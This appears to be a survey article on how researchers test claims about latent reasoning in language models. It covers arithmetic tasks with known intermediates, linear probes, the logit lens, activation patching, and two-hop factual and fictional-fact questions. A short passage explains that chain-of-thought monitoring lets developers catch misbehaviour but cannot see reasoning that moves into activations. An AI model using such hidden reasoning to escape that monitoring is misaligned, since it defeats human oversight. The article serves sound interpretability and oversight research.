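# Tasks with known intermediate quantities as tests of claims about latent reasoning

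## What a known intermediate is and what it can test

In latent reasoning, a language model computes intermediate steps in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, without writing those steps out. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes its reasoning steps as text before its answer. Nobody can read latent reasoning directly, so researchers test claims about it on problems whose steps they already know. To work out (6 + 5) × 3, for example, a person would normally add 6 and 5 to get 11, then multiply by 3 to get 33. The 11 is a known intermediate, a value that the task's designer can compute in advance and would expect on the way to the answer, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the output. If a model takes the same route, a tool that accurately reads its latent reasoning should find an 11 in the activations before the model outputs 33.

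But a model need not take that route. It could multiply first, getting 18 and 15, and add those to reach 33 without computing 11, or it could have memorised the answer. Researchers call it a shortcut when a model reaches the right answer without the intended intermediate. Liang and Pan (2026) point out in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that correct answers do not reveal whether a model took a shortcut. If a tool finds no 11, the tool may have missed it or the model may never have computed it. A tool can also find an 11 that the model never computed, because some tools can do the addition themselves.

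### Where latent reasoning takes place

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads and updates. At the first layer, it holds little beyond the identity of the token. After the last layer, a single matrix turns it into scores for the possible next tokens.

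Latent reasoning can happen within a single forward pass, which is one trip through all the model's layers. Liang and Pan call this implicit reasoning. Given "(6 + 5) × 3 =", the model must begin its answer as soon as the pass over the equals sign ends. If the model computes 11 along the way, it must do so in an earlier layer than the one that multiplies it by 3, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit in one pass.

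An ordinary model turns its final hidden vector into a token and reads that token back in. A latent chain-of-thought model skips the token and feeds the vector itself back in, for several rounds, before it answers. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) names Coconut as an early example. In such a model, the 11 might sit in one of the vectors fed back, called latent vectors. These vectors have more room for information than tokens do. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden vector with 2,560 entries at about 40,960 bits. These figures are upper limits and don't measure how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

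The remaining setting is the looped model, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes the aim as performing intermediate steps in the hidden states instead of decoding them into text. In a looped model, the 11 could appear after one pass through the block and the 33 after a later pass. The division into these settings is conventional, and Zhu and colleagues instead distinguish between reusing layers to deepen a computation and carrying a hidden state along a sequence to lengthen it.

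Readable reasoning matters for oversight because developers can monitor what a model writes to itself and catch misbehaviour. OpenAI has said it did this while training a model, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* This monitoring can't catch misbehaviour in reasoning that moves into activations, and concern about this grew in September 2026 after a report that OpenAI's Astra model loops its layers.

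### Reading a value out of the activations

A readout tool is any method that turns activations into words, numbers or labels. The most common is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a value from activations. For the running example, the researcher writes many prompts of the form (a + b) × c, runs the model on each, and saves the residual stream h at one layer and one token position, such as the equals sign. The label for each saved vector is the sum a + b. Training finds a weight vector w and a constant k that bring w·h + k as close as possible to the labels, and the researcher then checks the fit on prompts held back from training. If the probe returns 11 for (6 + 5) × 3 and is right about the other held-back prompts, the sum is decodable at that layer and position, meaning that a tool can recover it, whether or not the model uses it.

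A linear probe can recover a sum that the model never computed, because a sum is linear in its parts. Suppose the model has stored 6 and 5 but has not added them. Some direction u recovers the first number from the activation vector h, so u·h = 6, and another direction v recovers the second, so v·h = 5. Then (u + v)·h = 11, and a probe that learns the weight vector u + v returns the right sum on every prompt by doing the addition itself. A classifier that picks one of the possible totals has the same problem. With t = (u + v)·h, it can give each candidate total s the score s·t − s²/2, which is linear in t and highest when s = t. For t = 11, the candidates 10, 11 and 12 score 60, 60.5 and 60.

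The partial products of the rival route, 6 × 3 and 5 × 3, are harder for a probe to predict from the digits alone, because a product is not linear in its factors. But for two independent digits drawn uniformly from 1 to 9, the best linear formula in the digits explains 88% of the variance of their product, so a probe could reach that level even if the model had not multiplied them.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows the problem in trained networks. The networks had to find ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, the digit of a number N at position D in base B. The formula suggests four stages: the power, the quotient, the whole part, and the remainder. Linear probes recovered these stages better than the raw inputs alone would allow. But the stages were also substantially decodable before training. An untrained network mixes its inputs in many arbitrary ways, and a probe can use these mixtures.

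A flexible probe may also memorise the labels it is trained on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of that period. Its control task keeps the same words and the same set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them well only by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it was much better at memorising labels even though the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task.

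*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity does not show this for a sum. If a researcher gave each pair of digits a random label between 2 and 18, a linear probe on separately stored digits would fit those labels badly and the true sums perfectly, so selectivity would be high even though the model had not added the digits.

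*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) proposes a baseline that suits arithmetic better. It trains the same kind of probe on the digits themselves, each written as a vector with a single 1 marking the digit, and calls the resulting accuracy the copy ceiling. A linear probe cannot exceed this ceiling if the model state holds only separate encodings of the two digits, f(a) + g(b). For a plain sum the ceiling is already 100%, so no linear probe can show that a model added 6 and 5. For (a + b) mod 5, the remainder after division by 5, the ceiling is lower, and accuracy above it means that the model has combined the digits. The protocol requires a further test to establish that the value was computed, and another to establish that it was used.

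The logit lens dispenses with training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer, describes the result as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In the running example, a researcher runs the prompt once, saves h at the equals sign after each layer, applies the formula to each saved vector, and looks for consecutive layers where "11" ranks high before "33" outranks it.

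The lens is not trained on sums, so it cannot learn to add. But it can easily miss an 11 that is there. Early layers use different coordinates from the output layer, so the readout there tends to be gibberish, and a number split into several tokens has no single score to look up. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) combined the lens with a probe for this reason. On 4,401 arithmetic prompts that a model answered correctly, it first checked whether the intermediate value was among the lens's ten highest tokens, then trained a probe in case the value was present in another form.

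When the correct intermediate appears in the lens's top ten, it also matters how often wrong numbers appear there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a refined version of the lens returned "forty" after a line of 40 characters, but it also returned 39, 41 and 43. If 10 and 12 appeared as often as 11 on (6 + 5) × 3, the lens would show only that the model had a rough expectation of the number's size, not that it had computed 11.

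### Changing a value and watching the answer

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run and records how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) reduces the basic experiment to two prompts and three forward passes. Applied to the running example:

1. Run "(2 + 7) × 4 =", which gives 36, and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Run "(6 + 5) × 3 =", which gives 33.
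3. Run "(6 + 5) × 3 =" again, but overwrite the activation at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from there.

If the activation carried the sum, the last run now holds 9 in place of 11. It still has its own factor of 3, so it should answer 27. Neither prompt gives 27 by itself, and this is why the other prompt deserves care. Had the researcher taken the activation from "(4 + 5) × 3 =", whose own answer is 27, a patch that carried over the finished answer, or just the digit 4, would have produced 27 too. With (2 + 7) × 4 most of the alternatives come apart:

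| What the patched activation carries | Answer to (6 + 5) × 3 after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 33 |
| The sum, 9 | 27 |
| Both addends, 2 and 7, not yet added | 27 |
| Only the first addend, 2 | 21 |
| Only the second addend, 7 | 39 |
| Only the factor, 4 | 44 |
| The partial product 2 × 4 | 23 |
| The partial product 7 × 4 | 46 |
| The finished answer, 36 | 36 |

An answer of 23 or 46 would be good evidence for the route that multiplies first. An answer of 27 could mean that the activation stores 9, or that it stores 2 and 7 and later layers either add them or multiply each by 3. Patching the whole activation cannot distinguish these two cases. To separate them, a researcher has to examine the activation itself, for instance by checking whether 2 + 7, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 produce the same pattern in it.

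*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the method a formal basis. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that the network computes x + y first. If researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at the supposed location of x + y with those from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis holds if, for every pair of inputs, the patched network gives the same output as the algorithm does when its value of x + y is replaced in the same way. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs on which the two agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

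The same work contains a small network that shows why probing alone cannot replace intervention. For inputs i, j and k, its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output layer gives them weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit finds i + j without error, but overwriting that unit does not change the output because its weight is 0.

Patching can also mislead, because the replacement may carry part of the answer along with the intermediate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the researchers replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. The "ant" direction might have contained part of the answer "6", so they also swapped the directions for the answers themselves and compared the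 depths at which the two swaps worked. If the animal swap had worked by carrying the answer, it should have taken effect at the same depth as the answer swap. It took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal before computing the number of legs.

### A ladder of claims

Statements about an intermediate differ a good deal in strength. In ascending order, and for the 11 in (6 + 5) × 3, they are:

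1. The value is decodable: a readout tool returns 11.
2. It is at a certain place: the 11 belongs to particular layers and token positions and not to others.
3. It is causally used: changing the 11 to 9 at that place changes the answer to 27.
4. It is necessary: without the 11 the model no longer reaches 33.
5. The whole procedure is the intended one: the model adds 6 and 5, multiplies the result by 3, and gets its answer in no other way.

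Decoding an intermediate does not reliably show where the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences built so that the logical relation between their object phrases was a known intermediate. Probes found this relation at nearly every location examined, and subtracting the score on a control task made no qualitative difference. Patching showed that the relation mattered at only a few locations. The order in which intermediates appear across layers can help locate them. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the refined lens in the Anthropic study showed 21 first, 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers of Claude Opus 4.5, and patching pointed to the same depths.

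Another of the Anthropic experiments shows that in a large model, too, a quantity can be decodable without being causally used. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the internal directions for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed Claude's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but Claude still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally decodable in both kinds of task, but only the answers about the author depended on it.

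Testing whether an intermediate is necessary requires patching in a different direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising, which copies activations from an intact run into a corrupted one to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into an intact run to test whether the original ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a model stores the 11 in two places and either copy is enough, restoring one copy brings back 33, but corrupting one does no harm. If a step needs two inputs together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. Some models also have backup components that activate when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost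 effect. Similarly, a model that computes both 11 × 3 and 18 + 15 would still produce 33 after losing the 11, even if it normally relied on it.

The claim about the whole procedure is the hardest to support. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z without error, and tested all three possible partial sums. Through layer 4 the model represented the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only the total. In between, X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, but it accounted for only some of the inputs. The researchers concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so no single intended intermediate describes it. They also note that any task has infinitely many algorithms, because one can always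 add useless steps. Other researchers have proved the sharper result that many algorithms can fit the same network.

Even flawless patching data can fit more than one procedure. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse experiments that patch one site at a time. Suppose site A holds the sum a and a later site B holds the product b. In the unpatched run of (6 + 5) × 3, a is 11 and b is 33. If the researcher patches A, the network recomputes B, so b = 3a. If the researcher patches B, a stays at 11. The quantity (a − 11)(b − 3a) is zero in both cases, so an account in which the answer is b and an account in which the answer is b plus some multiple of that quantity make identical predictions for every one-site patch. The researcher can distinguish them only by setting both sites at once, for example to a = 9 and b = 33, which makes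 the quantity −12.

This blind spot grows with the number of sites. For straight-line connections like b = 3a, and for accounts written as polynomials of degree three or less, single patches miss 30.0% of the dimensions in which accounts can differ with two sites and 71.4% with five. Real networks may behave better than the worst case. Kadu and colleagues ran joint patches on a well-studied pair of attention heads that help GPT-2 small pick the right name to end a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The single-site measurement therefore held for this pair, but the joint patches were needed to show it.

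### What a task needs

How far up the ladder a study can get depends partly on the task. The intermediate must be absent from both prompt and output, or a tool may find a copy of it. With digits from 1 to 9 there are 729 problems of the form (a + b) × c, and 117 of them break this rule. In 81 the factor is 1, so the sum is also the answer, and in 36 the sum equals the factor, as in (1 + 2) × 3. It also matters where the tool reads. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which probed for the carries and result digits of written-out additions, avoided reading a result digit from a token that already contained it. A designer can also hold the answer constant while the sum varies. Since 4 × 9, 9 × 4, 12 × 3 and 18 × 2 all make 36, a tool that tracks only the answer would show no difference between them.

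The prompt must also determine the intermediate uniquely. In (6 + 5) × 3, the brackets identify 11 as the intermediate. In 4 + 7 + 2, the partial sum could be 11, 9 or 6, depending on the order of addition. A study that looked only for 11 would wrongly conclude that a model that adds 7 and 2 first computes no intermediate. Questions about people and places have the same problem when a description fits more than one person or place.

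The last requirement is that the intermediate be hard to bypass, and the sum in (6 + 5) × 3 is easy to bypass. A model can memorise 729 answers, though a designer can counter this with larger numbers and combinations held back from training. A model can also add 18 and 15, which is harder to prevent because the distributive law, a × c + b × c = (a + b) × c, holds for numbers of any size. It holds for remainders too, so switching to modular arithmetic does not help. Replacing the addition with an arbitrary table of results would remove this route, but no model would have met the resulting task outside the experiment. With factual questions, the usual bypass is an association between the words of the prompt and the answer, so designers filter out questions that a model can answer without the linking fact.

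## Two-step questions about real facts

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then that his mother was called Lula. Each recall is called a hop. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated person, place or thing that links the two facts, like the 11 in (6 + 5) × 3. Models learn facts like these in ordinary training, so a researcher can test them without teaching them an artificial task. But models may also have learned a direct association between "Superstition" and Lula, which would let them answer without recalling Stevie Wonder.

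### Testing each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. In one example, the first triplet (e₁, r₁, e₂) is (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder), and the second (e₂, r₂, e₃) is (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Treating each relation as a function gives the answer as e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁)), and e₂ is the bridge. Their dataset has 45,595 two-hop prompts, built from 52 combinations of relations.

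For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to him and checked whether the score fell. If the model did not perform the first hop, the score would fall about half the time. When they changed the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", the score fell for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, at the best layer. When they changed the relation instead, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%. Changing the relation is the more demanding test because it leaves the song's title in the prompt, and the title alone may suggest Stevie Wonder.

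The test of the second hop compared two predictions: the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop prompt, and those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The closer the two sets of probabilities, the higher the consistency score. The researchers then adjusted the activation h at one layer in the direction that most steeply raised the recall score for Stevie Wonder:

h(α) = h + α · ∇recall(h)

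If the model uses its recall of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, consistency should rise as α increases from zero. It rose for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest, compared with 50% for an untrained network. So the evidence for the second hop was weaker, and it did not grow with model size.

In the smallest model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when the song was changed. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%. But if 71% pass one test and 64% pass the other, about 45% would pass both even if the two outcomes were independent. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from slightly different layers, but the joint figure adds little evidence that the model recalls the bridge and uses it on the same prompts. The joint pass rate was much higher for some types of question. When the prompt asked for the national anthem of a country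 identified by its president, 66% to 82% passed both tests, depending on the model and on which part of the description changed.

The study did not filter out shortcuts. It measured consistency rather than correct answers, so a model with a mistaken belief about Stevie Wonder's mother could still pass. The paper says the results might understate latent reasoning, because the experiments tested one layer at a time and only one possible pathway. It also suggests that the flat result for the second hop might reflect a limit of the architecture or of how models are trained.

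### Removing the shortcuts

"The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" has two hops, but a model can complete it without identifying France (e₂) because so many documents mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris (e₃) together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2024 study, introduced SOCRATES, a dataset that excludes questions on which a model could reach e₃ without e₂.

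One filter removes questions whose head entity e₁ and answer e₃ might have appeared together in training. If no document mentions both, the model cannot have learned a direct association between them from a single text. Other filters address guessing, where a model gives the most common answer for that kind of question or answers from only part of the query, for instance by ignoring a relation. The researchers chose relations and facts that make guessing difficult, then removed the cases where a model might still have guessed.

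A model can also fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts. Latent composability, the score used with SOCRATES, therefore counts only two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 200 two-hop questions and answers 160 of them correctly without writing anything first, its latent composability is 80%.

The best models reached about 80% when the bridge was a country, and about 5% when it was a year. They did far better with a chain of thought, so their difficulty was in combining the facts silently. The study's analysis of activations offers a partial explanation, which is that models form a representation of the bridge more often on the types of question where they compose well. It doesn't explain why models would represent a country more readily than a year. Perhaps texts about a person or a landmark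 mention its country repeatedly and a date only once. A country may also be an easier bridge because a rough idea of the region is sometimes enough to get the answer, whereas being off by one year usually leads to a different event.

A model could correctly complete "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is" without ever identifying Peru. Even if no training document mentioned Machu Picchu and Spanish together, the model could go from Machu Picchu to South America and from there to Spanish. A correct answer that survives the filters is good evidence that the model combined separately learned pieces of information. It does not show whether one of those pieces was the bridge entity the designer intended, at which layer the model combined them, or whether a single readable representation of "Peru" existed at any point.

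The filter for shared documents is an approximation. The companies behind closed models do not publish their training data, so researchers search other large collections of text and assume they are similar. A question may pass the filter only because the one document that mentions both entities is missing from the collection. The filter can also be too strict, since a model may go through the bridge even when a direct association is available. Researchers can avoid the search by teaching a model invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did, but models are much worse at combining such facts than real ones.

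### Chains that run through numbers

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published results on questions whose bridges are mostly numbers. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The bridge must be exact, because 85 and 87 lead to different elements.

A program assembled the questions from templates. Each began with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. Another template turned the number into an element, a US state (by order of joining the union) or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. Further templates asked for the state's flower or motto, or for the winner's date of birth. A three-hop question might ask for the flower of the state whose position in the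 order of joining the union is the atomic number of chlorine. Chlorine's atomic number is 17, the 17th state is Ohio, and Ohio's flower is the scarlet carnation.

Several rules made guessing and shortcuts unlikely to work. Every template had so many possible answers and intermediate values that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. No template occurred twice in one question, which excluded circular cases such as the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work as alternative names. "The 17th US president" appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that a model may treat it as a name, which would reduce a two-hop question to one hop. He did not search any training data, so the case against memorised answers depends on it being unlikely that anyone has written about these combinations.

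A model might also reason in text that the researcher doesn't see. The models had to answer immediately, and a response with any words before the answer counted as wrong. This was harder to enforce for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because users cannot turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples, limited the reply to 20 tokens and marked any response with reasoning attached as wrong. The company that relayed the requests might still have failed to pass on some of the reasoning. He put the chance that this had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini's near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against such inflation, since a model that was writing out its steps should have been able to answer those too.

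Scores were highest when the question was followed by filler tokens, which are text without content that the model reads before it answers. The filler here was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. GPT-4, from 2023, answered only 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, so the ability has grown a good deal since the LLaMA-2 experiments. Missing facts explain few of the remaining errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when allowed to reason in text.

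Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% with two hops to 34% with three, a loss of a little over two-fifths of its correct answers. The same proportional drop would leave about 19% with four hops, but every model tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The questions differ between lengths, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the limit on dependent steps set by the number of layers. So do the results on addition, where Gemini got 89% right when asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, which it can look up in parallel, but 36% when it had to name the element with that sum as its atomic number. Looking facts up in the prompt was much easier than recalling them. Given a table for each hop and several repeats of the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of those with four.

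OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. On a set of problems chosen to show Astra's limits, Astra did well on some and badly on others, while Sol did badly on all of them. Because the problems were selected this way, the results don't give an overall rate to compare with Gemini's 60%. If Astra does loop its layers, it can carry out more dependent steps before answering, but comparing two models can't show that looping caused the difference.

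### What filler tokens contribute

Counting to 300 helps, which is odd because filler gives the model more token positions but no more layers, so it cannot lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The content of the filler hardly matters. In an earlier study of competition mathematics, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% with counting, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with nonsense Latin. But on generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, whereas repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

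In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what happens at the filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks asks two-hop questions, such as the last letter of an Indian state's capital. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Other questions ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On these, the logit lens showed one number at the early filler positions, the other at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still decodable but the sum was missing.

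On a task with a longer chain of calculations, the intermediate quantities appeared in the same order of depth with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. This is what we would expect if filler provides more room for the usual computation without adding steps.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what is stored at the filler positions. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, Mozart's age at death plus 93 could be paired with someone else's age at death plus 93. They copied the filler positions' stored data, which later positions read, from one question into the other. The answer to the question that supplied the data rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but because both questions add the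 same number, the copied data may have held the finished total rather than the recalled number. In a further test on sums of two facts, copying only the positions where one of the recalled numbers was decodable reproduced most of the effect, and copying the other positions did almost nothing. This makes it more likely that the recalled numbers matter.

### Sorting questions by what the activations contain

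A score over thousands of questions does not show which individual answers the model reached through the bridge. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, proposed a way to tell from the activations. They first sorted questions by each model's behaviour. A question went into the shortcut set if the model could still produce the answer when part of the prompt was hidden, such as the subject or one of the relations. It went into the latent-reasoning set if the model showed no shortcut, the question had a single answer, and the model named the bridge when it wrote out its reasoning. For LLaMA-2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 questions went into the shortcut set, 328 went into the latent-reasoning set, and the rest went into neither.

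Their metric reads the activations at the last token of the subject, for instance "Machu Picchu". It works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens at the middle-to-upper layers and keep the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens.
2. Collect the words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the bridge, and do the same for the answer.
3. Compute the attribute rate of each, AR(b) for the bridge and AR(o) for the answer, as the share of the 1,000 tokens found among its words.
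4. Take the Attribute Rate Ratio, log(AR(b)/AR(o)). A positive value counts as latent reasoning, and zero or below as a shortcut.

In LLaMA-2 7B, the attribute rate of the bridge was 58% on the latent-reasoning set and 5% on the shortcut set, while the attribute rate of the answer was similar on both, at 38% and 35%. The natural log of the ratio of the bridge's rate to the answer's is therefore about 0.42 for latent reasoning and −1.95 for shortcuts. Using this log ratio to classify the questions gave the correct label for 88% of the latent-reasoning questions and 90% of the shortcuts, and results for seven other models were similar.

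These accuracies are less impressive than they look because the researchers tested the rule on the same sets of questions they used to derive it. Shortcuts are also much more common than latent reasoning, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. With the figures for LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio would correctly label about 288 latent-reasoning questions and mislabel about 182 shortcuts, so 39% of the questions labelled as latent reasoning would be shortcuts. The sets may also favour the metric. A question could enter the latent-reasoning set only if the model named the bridge in a chain of thought, and a model that readily does this may have words about the bridge active at the subject whether or not it uses them.

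Other experiments address that last doubt. When the researchers suppressed bridge-related words in the activations at the subject and left answer-related words alone, the probability of the correct answer fell, so the model was using at least some of this information. To encourage shortcuts, they also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on text in which subjects and answers appeared together. On the latent-reasoning questions, the bridge's attribute rate then fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed.

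The most independent check used questions from another dataset, each accompanied by a passage about the first hop. If a model goes through the bridge, a passage that supplies a different bridge should be more likely to change its answer. This held for LLaMA-2 7B, where the ratio was positive for 46% of the questions on which a false passage changed a correct answer and 23% of those on which it did not. Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all this validation is indirect. Nobody knows the model's true route for any set of questions, so the metric can only be compared with other signs of that route.

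### Deleting the evidence for a step

If the facts are in the prompt, a researcher can remove one and see whether the model still answers correctly. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with existing benchmarks whose questions come with supporting passages and an annotated chain of steps. For each question a model answered correctly, they deleted the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often the model no longer gave the correct answer. A three-step question scores one third if only one deletion leads to a wrong answer. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the average score over these questions.

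With three recent models, the average failure rate was 27.4% on the MuSiQue benchmark and about 17% on two others. Most correct answers stayed correct without the evidence for a step that the annotations present as essential. Even on two benchmarks designed to make shortcuts harder, the rates were 43.5% and 48.9%. Deleting similar amounts of background text barely changed accuracy on most of these benchmarks, so the failures came mainly from the missing evidence.

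A low rate does not prove that the models skipped the step. If someone deletes the passage naming the singer of "Superstition", a model may remember that it was Stevie Wonder and still follow the intended steps. Tao and colleagues removed this possibility by rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions with fictional people and works. They also added a complete competing path for each step. In one example, the question is about a manuscript by a man's son. The text also describes a manuscript by his nephew, displayed in a different museum, so a model that only looks for a museum can't tell which one to name.

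The rate on the rebuilt questions rose to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of one of the competing paths, which suggests that the model had followed a complete chain after choosing the wrong person or object at some step.

The method shows that a model needs each piece of evidence, but not that it combines the pieces in its activations, since a model that writes out its reasoning needs them too. The method also can't be applied directly to recalled facts, because there is no passage to delete. A researcher could instead edit a single fact inside the model, for example to make someone else the singer of "Superstition", and check whether the answer about the singer's mother changes. Yang and colleagues report that such edits often fail to carry over to facts that depend on the edited one.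 That would happen if the model had stored the two-step answer separately, but also if the edit had changed how the model completes one particular sentence and left the fact in place elsewhere.

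## Two-step questions about invented facts

Editing a real fact leaves in place everything else the model learned about it, including any direct association between the song and the singer's mother. Invented facts come without such associations. The researcher makes up the people, places and links between them, writes every document that mentions them, and so knows whether two facts ever appeared together. For the real facts in SOCRATES, this could only be estimated by searching other collections of text.

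### Fictional couples and their birthplaces

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on facts about fictional couples. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is which city Russ's spouse was born in, so Hay is the bridge entity.

The researchers generated 693 such sets of person, spouse and city. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, to show the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the researchers trained the models only on the single facts, with the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents, and kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote each question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact rather than one wording.

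The four models, which included Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance, and Llama got nothing right. Accuracy can miss a weak tendency towards the right answer, so the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. They compared this with a chance baseline, the loss when the correct answers were shuffled among the test questions. If Llama had given Showing even slightly more probability than some other character's birthplace, its loss on the correct answers would have been lower than the baseline. The two losses were almost identical throughout training.

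One possible cause is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order, since it has to recall the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if this were the only problem, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. The researchers tried training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into later ones, which barely reduced the loss. They also trained Llama to make the bridge readable by the logit lens at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for the test questions.

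Llama did answer some two-hop questions correctly when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts, mixed with those about ten other couples. Success with facts given in the prompt can be fragile, since Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises.

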